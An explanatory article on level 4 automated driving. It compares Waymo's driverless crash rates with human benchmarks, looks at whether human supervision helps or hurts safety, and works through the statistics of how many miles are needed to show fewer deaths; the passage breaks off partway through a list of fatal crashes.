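# Level 4 automated driving: safety relative to human drivers, and the effect of human supervision on risk

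## What is a level 4 system, and who can supervise it?

A level 4 automated driving system (ADS) drives a vehicle within set conditions and, if it cannot continue, brings the vehicle to a safe stop without help from a person. Most people encounter the technology in robotaxis. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026, the company had more than 4,000 driverless cars in 14 cities, according to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026). Its rivals include Tesla and Amazon's Zoox.

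One claim about level 4 systems is that they can count as safe because they crash much less often than human drivers, although they still crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. A separate claim is that letting people watch the system and take control makes it less safe, because people's attention drifts when a machine rarely fails and a hurried takeover can go wrong.

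Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose that human drivers crash four times per million miles and an ADS on its own crashes once. A supervisor might lower the ADS's rate to 0.7 by preventing more crashes than he causes, or raise it to 1.5 by causing more than he prevents. The system is far safer than human drivers in both cases. Suppose instead that an immature ADS crashes eight times per million miles alone and three times with an alert person at the wheel. Supervision helps a great deal, but the system is still unfit to drive by itself. To test the claim about crashes, researchers must compare the ADS with human drivers, but to test the claim about supervision, they must compare the same ADS with and without a person who can intervene.

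### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, an engineering association, defines the numbered levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation that can drive anywhere a typical driver can). Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University objects in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021) that the levels reflect an engineer's view of the car more than a driver's. A simpler way for the person in the seat to distinguish levels 2, 3 and 4 is by who must notice when something goes wrong and who must respond.

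A level 2 system steers and controls speed, but it can recognize only some of the objects and events on the road, so the driver has to watch the traffic all the time and correct the system when necessary. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are level 2 systems.

At level 3 the ADS does all the driving while it is on. It must detect its own failures and limits and issue a request to intervene, and the person must then take over. Until then the person may look away from the road but must remain receptive to a request. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which nobody needs to watch. The person must also notice an evident mechanical failure, such as a burst tire, even if no request comes. Koopman doubts that ordinary drivers can do this, pointing out in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a fault obvious to an automotive engineer may mean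 nothing to a driver absorbed in a film.

At level 4 the ADS must both notice and respond. Anyone in the car is a passenger while the system drives, and may sleep.

Three terms make the difference between levels 3 and 4 exact:

- The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to drive: roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. It may be very small. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, by daylight, at up to 25 mph.
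- The **fallback** is the response when the system fails or is about to leave its operational design domain. At level 3 the fallback is the person's job. At level 4 the ADS must be able to perform it.
- The **minimal risk condition** is the stable, stopped state that the fallback aims for when the trip cannot continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder, or it may simply stop in its lane.

Level 3 and 4 systems must enforce the limits of their own operational design domain, which level 2 systems need not do. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that this matters more without a driver, because traditional safety engineering often left such limits to human judgment, as when a pilot decides not to fly into a storm. A driverless car has to refuse a trip outside its limits and respond safely if the weather changes halfway.

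A "minimal risk" stop still carries some risk, because a robotaxi that stops when it cannot handle a situation may avoid a crash but block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen cite the San Francisco Fire Department's count of 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, though nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person.

A system's level also doesn't show that it is safe. The manufacturer assigns the level to describe what it intends the system to do, and according to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively verify it. Calling a car "level 4" therefore means that the ADS is responsible for responding to a failure, but doesn't indicate how well it does so.

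### A blocked lane in heavy rain

Consider a car on a divided highway in heavy rain. A broken-down truck blocks its lane.

With a level 2 system, the driver must see the truck and make sure the car brakes or changes lane. The system may react, but the driver cannot count on it. The driver must also judge whether the rain has become too heavy for the system to work properly. The definition of level 2 does not require the system to warn a driver who is looking at a phone.

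With a level 3 system, the ADS must detect the truck and respond to it if the rain is still within its operational design domain. If the rain exceeds that limit, or if the ADS cannot get past the truck, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then looks up, works out what is happening and steers around the truck or pulls over. If the person does not respond, some vehicles stop in their lane, which is also risky because other traffic may be approaching fast from behind on a wet road.

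A level 4 system must handle the same events without relying on anyone in the car. It passes the truck or stops behind it. If it cannot find a way around, it may ask a remote person to suggest a path, which the ADS then drives. When the rain becomes too heavy, the ADS stops, outside the traffic lanes if it can, and turns on the hazard lights. A car with a steering wheel might also alert the person in the driver's seat, who could choose to drive on. If that person is asleep, the car still reaches a minimal risk condition and the trip ends early.

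### The people who might supervise

In everyday use, "supervision" can refer to several jobs. SAE International uses it only for the driver's job at levels 1 and 2, which is to monitor the system and respond when it acts wrongly. The table compares that job with four others.

| Person | What the person can see | Time to act | What the person can command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a level 2 car | The road and the car's behavior, directly | Often no warning; the driver must react as the hazard develops | Steering, brakes and accelerator, immediately |
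| Level 3 driver who must answer a request | The road, after looking up | At least several seconds after a request; possibly none after an evident mechanical failure | Steering, brakes and accelerator, on taking over |
| Safety driver in a level 4 car | The road and the car's behavior, directly | Often no warning, because the ADS may not detect its own error | Steering, brakes and accelerator |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and other data from the vehicle | Usually longer, since the ADS keeps driving or waits at a stop | Information, a new path or permission to proceed |
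| Remote driver | Usually only what arrives over a wireless link | Real time, less any delay in the link | Steering, braking and acceleration, overruling the ADS |

A safety driver is a trained employee who does much the same work as a level 2 driver. The ADS is still level 4, because SAE International classifies a system by the product its manufacturer intends to build, and the safety driver is there for testing. An employee who watches from a seat other than the driver's is called a safety monitor and usually cannot reach the full set of driving controls.

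In remote driving, a person operates the vehicle in real time, whereas in remote assistance, the ADS does all the driving. In one of SAE International's examples of remote assistance, a level 4 vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed. A vehicle that needs a remote person to perform its fallback, even occasionally, is level 3, regardless of how the company labels it.

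Another limitation of remote assistants is that they normally become involved only when a vehicle calls. Koopman told AutoVision News (*AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*) that the safety problem would be a vehicle that is "driving confused without realizing it" and does not call. Koopman and Widen describe one such error, in which a robotaxi following a long articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. An alert safety driver might have braked in time, but a remote assistant waiting for a call would have had no reason to look.

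Passengers have no supervisory duty at level 4, although some manufacturers let them take over. A level 3 system must hand over control on request, since the person may have felt a mechanical fault that the sensors missed. A level 4 system may delay the handover, for instance until the car has finished a tight curve. SAE International also allows designers to rule out takeover during the fallback "in order to reduce crash risk". The industry's own definitions thus give some support to the claim that human supervision can increase risk, though SAE International offers no crash data for it there. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes level 4 as automation in which the driver may not intervene, which is stricter than the definition it summarizes.

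In some vehicles, passengers cannot take control even in an emergency. Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice in which NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified it. Tesla's older robotaxis have steering wheels and brake pedals, and at first they carried safety drivers. Remote staff remain in place for the Cybercab, and after a crash it brakes to a stop and connects to Tesla's support service, as BGR reports in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (2026).

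### Applying evidence from levels 2 and 3

Much of the research on supervision concerns levels 2 and 3, because both depend on a person and both are practical to study. Level 2 cars are widely on sale, and researchers can imitate level 3 cars, which are very rare, in a driving simulator. Level 4 offers fewer opportunities for study, and there is little public data. American rules require companies to report crashes, but IIHS notes that companies need not disclose how many miles they drive or whether a human driver was present for those miles. Without both pieces of information, nobody outside a company can compare its crash rates with and without a safety driver.

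Findings from the lower levels apply to level 4 only if the person is doing a similar job. Studies of level 2 drivers are relevant to safety drivers because both must catch errors that the system has not detected, but the comparison must allow for safety drivers' training, working hours and employers' checks on their attention. Studies of how people respond to a level 3 car's request to take over are relevant to a level 4 car that invites its passenger to resume driving. They have little relevance to a remote assistant deciding whether a bag in the road is empty.

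The frequency of failure has to be comparable too. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives the example of a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver would probably not trust it and would stay ready to brake at every one. As a system improves, people come to expect it to work and become slower to notice when it fails. A good level 4 system fails far less often than most experiments can reproduce. If this pattern continues, people will watch such a system even less well, but this extrapolation has not been tested.

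When a level 2 driver misses a hazard, there may be nobody else to respond to it, but when a level 4 passenger ignores an alert, the ADS performs its own fallback. Evidence that people supervise badly is therefore not enough to show that supervision does harm. A safety driver who daydreams and never touches the controls adds no crashes directly, though a company might release a weaker system because it counts on the driver to catch errors. Supervision makes a level 4 car less safe only if mistaken or clumsy interventions, together with any such misplaced reliance, cause more harm than successful interventions prevent.

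### Crash rates and confidence intervals

Both claims are comparisons of crash rates. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, usually in millions of miles. Over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, IIHS counted 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, or about 1.28 per million miles.

Chance affects any such count, so the same cars could drive another 50 million miles in the same conditions and have 55 crashes, or 70. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true long-run rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If crashes occur independently and the count is fairly large, the interval is approximately the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For 64 crashes, this gives 64 ± 1.96 × 8, or about 48 to 80 crashes, which is 0.97 to 1.59 per million miles.

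Fewer miles make the interval wider. Four crashes in 3.125 million miles also give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, but the interval runs from about 0.35 to 3.28. Calculating it requires an exact formula because the count is so small.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in deciding which crashes to count. Those errors can be large, because people fail to report around half of all crashes, while companies that run driverless cars have had to log even minor scrapes.

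## What does the crash record of driverless cars show?

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate how often its driverless cars crash. It reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver behind the wheel) through June 2026. The cars drove these miles in Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million).

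The company compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
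| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Over 271.3 million miles, these rates amount to about 182 crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, where human drivers would have had about 58. An exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human benchmark. The count may still rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm that an injury was serious and lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report. The serious-injury category also includes deaths, but Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to test them separately.

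The reductions have changed little as the fleet has grown. After 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 83% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's side of the comparison is a count of crashes. The human side is an estimate, which the company builds in five steps:

1. It takes police crash records from the counties where it operates and keeps passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use. This excludes freeways.
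2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, and a comparison with the lower number would be unfair to Waymo.
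3. It divides the total by official estimates of the miles that people drove in passenger vehicles on those roads.
4. For crashes with any injury, it adds an allowance for those that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. If police record only 68 of every 100, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or 47% higher.
5. It weights the benchmark by where its cars drive within each city.

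The last step can make a large difference. If human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, they average 2.8 crashes per million miles across the city. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8, the rate human drivers would average on the same mix of streets.

Waymo gets its crash data from the reports NHTSA requires of companies that run automated vehicles. It leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or nothing touched it, because police data do not count such vehicles either.

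The underreporting correction favors Waymo, but Waymo's injury crash rate would still be well below the human benchmark without it. The benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate, and reporting may differ from city to city. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. If human drivers fail to report some of those crashes, those benchmarks are too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

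The weighting cannot account for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Human drivers crash more often per mile late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other traffic does, the benchmark would also be too low for that reason. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

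*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed 2025 Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, examined 56.7 million rider-only miles through January 2025 and sorted the crashes into 11 types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest part of the reduction relative to human drivers. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these collisions involving an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer involving an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). They also had statistically significant reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and in single-vehicle injury crashes. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types.

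The figures through June 2026 follow the same pattern over almost five times the mileage. The table lists the main types of crash that injured someone.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
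| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Waymo does best with crashes that are often caused by the driver's own mistake, such as running off the road. It does less well with rear-end crashes, where the driver in front can do little about the car behind. It had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, which is not a significant difference.

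*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it could include every company that files crash reports with NHTSA. Jang used a language model to sort the written accounts of 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared the driverless ones with human crashes. The share of driverless crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human crashes, depending on which crashes Jang treated as serious enough to report. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the range was 0.23 to 0.46.

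The single-vehicle result is the better supported of the two. The model's classifications matched the crash type implied by other fields in the companies' reports only 74% of the time, but its errors made single-vehicle crashes look more common than they were, so correcting them strengthens the finding. No field in the reports can confirm a turn across another vehicle's path. When Jang used only the recorded vehicle movements and adjusted the human crashes to match driverless conditions, the data no longer ruled out equal shares.

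Shares of crash types also don't measure how often driverless cars crash. A fleet could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes only because it had many crashes of other kinds. Jang's results are consistent with Waymo's lower rates of intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they could not establish those rates on their own.

### An independent count

Outside researchers have also calculated Waymo's crash rate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, is the IIHS study that found 68% fewer crashes. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human total, whereas the IIHS researchers removed crashes that a person would not have reported from the automated total.

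The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, so the reports covered only 977 separate incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not crashes, such as contact with the arm of a parking gate. They also excluded two incidents whose accounts were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

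For each of these crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known company name. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. A complaint of pain usually did not count if the person then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and they discussed any disagreements. They judged 80 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups, which made up 22% of the 736.

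Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
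| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The rates are per million miles and exclude freeways. The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Human drivers did a much smaller share of their driving in San Francisco than Waymo did, which affects the combined human rate. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's mileage lowers the combined rate only from 4.06 to 3.84, and the reduction to 67%. For crashes with an injury, the reduction was 81%.

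The Austin result, which the IIHS press release gives as 4% higher than the human rate, is almost no evidence about safety there, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by the company's own comparison, had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. San Francisco's 25 crashes are more informative, with an interval of about 1.0 to 2.3 per million miles, the upper end of which is just below the human rate of 2.40.

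### How much the reporting rules matter

The choice of which crashes to count can reverse the result. Teoh and colleagues' sample of 736 company-reported crashes included 372 involving driverless Waymo cars. If they had compared all 372 with the crashes that human drivers report to the police, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, over 80% higher than the human rate. Crash rates also depend on how a crash is defined. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives rates of 14 to 64 per million miles for human ride-hail drivers and automated fleets in San Francisco, many times the 2.40 calculated from police reports for human drivers in the area.

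The finding therefore depends on how three researchers judged short accounts of crashes, but only a large error would bring Waymo up to the human rate. Waymo would have needed 203 reportable crashes to match that rate, so the researchers would have had to overlook more than two thirds of them. They also compared their judgments with any mention of police in the companies' reports. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. Even some of the crashes they counted against Waymo may never have been reported to the police.

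The two methods also give different human benchmarks. For Phoenix, the IIHS researchers put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.33 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 1.95. For Los Angeles, the figures are 1.73 and 2.49. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes is large enough to explain both gaps, since multiplying the lower figures by 1.47 gives 1.96 and 2.54.

The allowance does not explain the whole difference in San Francisco, where it raises the IIHS researchers' figure only from 1.27 to about 1.87, compared with Waymo's 6.71. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives the most weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which are largely in the dense city. Waymo's approach is more relevant if those streets really are that much more dangerous, but an outsider would want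 to see how Waymo gets a benchmark more than three times the adjusted IIHS figure. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash counts for each small area, so researchers can check the calculation.

Waymo's current rate of injury crashes in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, which is 47% below 1.27, the lowest of these figures for human drivers. The comparison disadvantages Waymo, because it counts every injury alleged in Waymo's reports but only the human crashes that were reported to the police. The existence of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is therefore much more certain than its size.

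### Empty cars and slow streets

A human-driven car always carries at least one person who can be hurt, but a robotaxi on its way to a pickup may be empty. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that the IIHS researchers counted. Known or possible injuries occurred in six of those 31 crashes, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the car had passengers.

In Jang's comparison, somebody was hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang considered only driverless cars with passengers, the share with an injury rose to 44% and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

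This 42% concerns how often a crash injures someone. Waymo also has fewer crashes, so the figure does not mean that empty cars account for 42% of its lower injury rate. As a rough calculation from the IIHS data, if all 64 crashes had caused known or possible injuries as often as those with passengers did, Waymo would have had about 0.58 such crashes per million miles instead of 0.42. That would be 66% below the human rate of 1.71, rather than 75%. This assumes that trips with and without passengers are otherwise alike, though they may differ in route, speed and time of day.

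Injuries to people outside the car are a better test, since they don't depend on whether anyone is inside. Waymo's cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists than human drivers do, reductions at least as large as the one for injury crashes overall. The IIHS data can't independently confirm this because they include only one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The rate for cyclists is slightly above the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher.

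The public benefits when a car that crashes has nobody in it. Teoh and colleagues point out that this benefit could shrink or disappear if robotaxis put more traffic on the road. But at an injury-crash rate 82% below the human rate, a robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before it caused as many injury crashes.

Road speed is harder to allow for. Both comparisons leave out freeways, but the remaining roads range from residential streets to wide roads with a 50 mph limit. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. The human share would rise to only 31% even if all the human crashes with an unknown speed limit happened on these slower roads. None of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, compared with 20% of human crashes.

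Nobody has published the miles that people and Waymo's cars drive at each speed limit, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates for each limit. Slow streets should make Waymo's crashes less severe, since collisions at lower speeds do less harm. Their effect on the number of crashes is less clear, because city streets have more intersections, pedestrians and parked cars per mile. Waymo's weighting by area removes part of the difference but does not match roads by speed. Slower roads are therefore more likely to have contributed to the reductions in serious injuries and airbag deployments than to the other reductions. The reductions in these severe crashes also may not hold on freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles and for which it does not yet publish a comparison.

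### Why so many crashes are from behind

*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), from thevergetoday.pages.dev, describes a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a road safety group. The group found that 45% of the crashes Waymo reported involved no passengers, so there was often nothing to trigger the rear or passenger-side airbags. It also found that about 80% of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers nationally.

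Waymo maintains that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. If some of them do not deploy when the car is empty, the comparison based on airbag deployments in the Waymo car would be biased, and the comparison that counts deployments in any vehicle in the crash would be less biased.

The figure of 80% is much higher than other counts, and the share of rear-end crashes depends on which crashes are included. In the IIHS study, 19 of the 64 reportable crashes (30%) were rear-end crashes, compared with 31% for human drivers. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, the share is nearly half. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them (62%).

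A high share of rear-end crashes is also to be expected if the cars avoid most other crashes. For every 100 injury crashes expected of human drivers, about 17 would be rear-end crashes and 83 would be other types. Waymo has roughly nine of each. Rear-end crashes therefore make up about half of Waymo's total, even though it has only about half as many of them as human drivers would.

The IIHS researchers found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 0.26 times per million miles, 40% less often than human drivers, at 0.43. This is evidence against the more serious possibility that the cars often cause other drivers to run into them by braking abruptly or stopping in odd places. The estimate rests on 13 crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the reduction might be due to chance, but the data do not suggest a large increase.

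The researchers found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Jang obtained a similar result for a wider group of companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.121 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is one, since each crash between two of them has one driver in front and one behind. Frequent sudden braking would also lower the ratio, because more vehicles would hit the driverless cars from behind, so the ratio should be read together with the rates per mile.

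Of the 48 rear-end crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, 24 happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver would have to stop. Another six happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Thirteen happened while it was moving, and four after it had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger. The car's behavior deserves the closest look in those last 17 crashes, though most of them may still have been the other driver's fault.

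### Company data and the missing mileage

Waymo supplies the mileage for both comparisons and writes the accounts of its own crashes, though like other driverless car companies it has an interest in the result. NHTSA penalized Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, for not fully reporting a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out part of nearly every crash account the team read, and some accounts entirely.

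The wording of such accounts can also influence the people or software reading them. The output of Jang's language model tended to follow the company's version of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the ratio of 0.121, although companies supply those as well.

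Only a very large error would erase Waymo's advantage. Its 64 crashes would match the human rate of 4.06 per million miles if its cars had driven about 16 million miles, which is less than a third of the mileage Waymo reported. Hiding crashes would also be risky, because the other driver, the police and insurers often know about them, and NHTSA can investigate. Studies of insurance claims, which do not rely on reports to NHTSA, also find lower rates for Waymo. Smaller errors are still possible, and regular outside audits of the mileage would help rule them out.

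Crash rates are harder to calculate for other companies. The IIHS researchers counted 41 reportable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars, but Cruise released too little mileage data for them to calculate a comparable rate. Whether 41 crashes is a good record depends on the miles driven: it would be excellent over 40 million miles but terrible over four million. Other operators release little or no mileage data, so a low count may mean only that a company has few cars on the road.

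The details that companies report cannot make up for what they leave out. Of the crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 35% were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of those involving Waymo's. This could mean that Cruise's cars had worse crashes or that they had fewer minor ones. Excluding the dominant operator barely changes Jang's ratio for rear-end crashes, which rises to 0.143, but the confidence interval then runs from zero to 0.45. The ratio still does not measure crashes per mile.

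Waymo's results cannot be applied to other companies, because two level 4 systems may have different sensors and software and drive on different roads. Assessing Tesla's robotaxis would require their own crash counts and mileage. Since some of them have carried human monitors, those figures would need to be separated by whether a person was on board to intervene. The IIHS researchers also warn that Waymo's results may not hold in cities where it does not yet operate.

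They want NHTSA to require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. Waymo supports the recommendations for fuller reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

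## How many miles does it take to show that fewer people die?

Waymo's cars injure people far less often than human drivers do, but they have not yet driven far enough to show that they also kill fewer people. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, reports 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in American traffic in 2013. Reported injuries were therefore about 70 times as common as deaths, and all injuries, including an estimate of unreported ones, were about 95 times as common. A fleet with hundreds of injury crashes, enough to measure their rate well, may have had only two or three deaths.

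A low injury rate makes a low death rate more likely, but injuries and deaths have partly different causes. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, and Waymo lists speeding, distraction and unbelted passengers among the other main causes. Alcohol can't impair an automated driver, and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit and requires passengers to wear seat belts. Waymo's death rate could therefore be even further below the human rate than its injury rate is.

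An automated system may have rare faults that no human driver has. Suppose that once every 50 million miles, a fault made a car drive at full speed into the side of a truck and killed someone. That would cause two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. But it would add only two injury crashes to the 67 that Waymo's cars now have over the same distance, a 3% rise that nobody could distinguish from chance.

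### A record without deaths

If a fleet has driven n miles without killing anyone, we can calculate an upper limit on its death rate. Let λ be the true number of deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the value of λ that makes this probability 5%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one death more than 95% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

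By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. Three divided by 1.3 million is about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, so that record was compatible with a death rate 200 times the human one.

To lower the limit to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive 3.00 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million. Kalra and Paddock reached the same figure with a slightly different formula. They noted that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

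Waymo had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million six months later. That is about 100 million miles in half a year, nine times the pace of Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet. Waymo has almost reached 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths.

### Measuring the rate and showing an improvement

The zero-death calculation gives the smallest possible mileage requirement. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. A count of x deaths has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96/√x as a share of the count, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

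If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and more than 11 billion to have an 80% chance.

| What the fleet must show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
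| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Waymo has already driven more than every distance in the injury column. For deaths, the distance needed depends mostly on how much safer the system is than human drivers. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to demonstrate. Larger improvements need an exact calculation, because Kalra and Paddock's approximation is inaccurate when the expected number of deaths is very small. With the same 80% chance of success, a system that halved the death rate would need about 1.8 billion miles, and one that cut it by 80% would need about 580 million. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach 1.8 billion miles in seven or eight years and 580 million around the end of 2027.

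The human death rate is uncertain and changes over time, but all these figures are based on a single fixed value. The rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet could spend years showing only that it is safer than human drivers were in the past.

### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

News reports and federal data give two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in the period and places that the 271.3 million miles cover:

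- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Waymo had stopped at a red light when another car ran into it from behind at high speed. The pileup involved six cars, killed one person and injured five, as SegmentFault relates. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* describes it as the first fatal crash involving a truly driverless vehicle.
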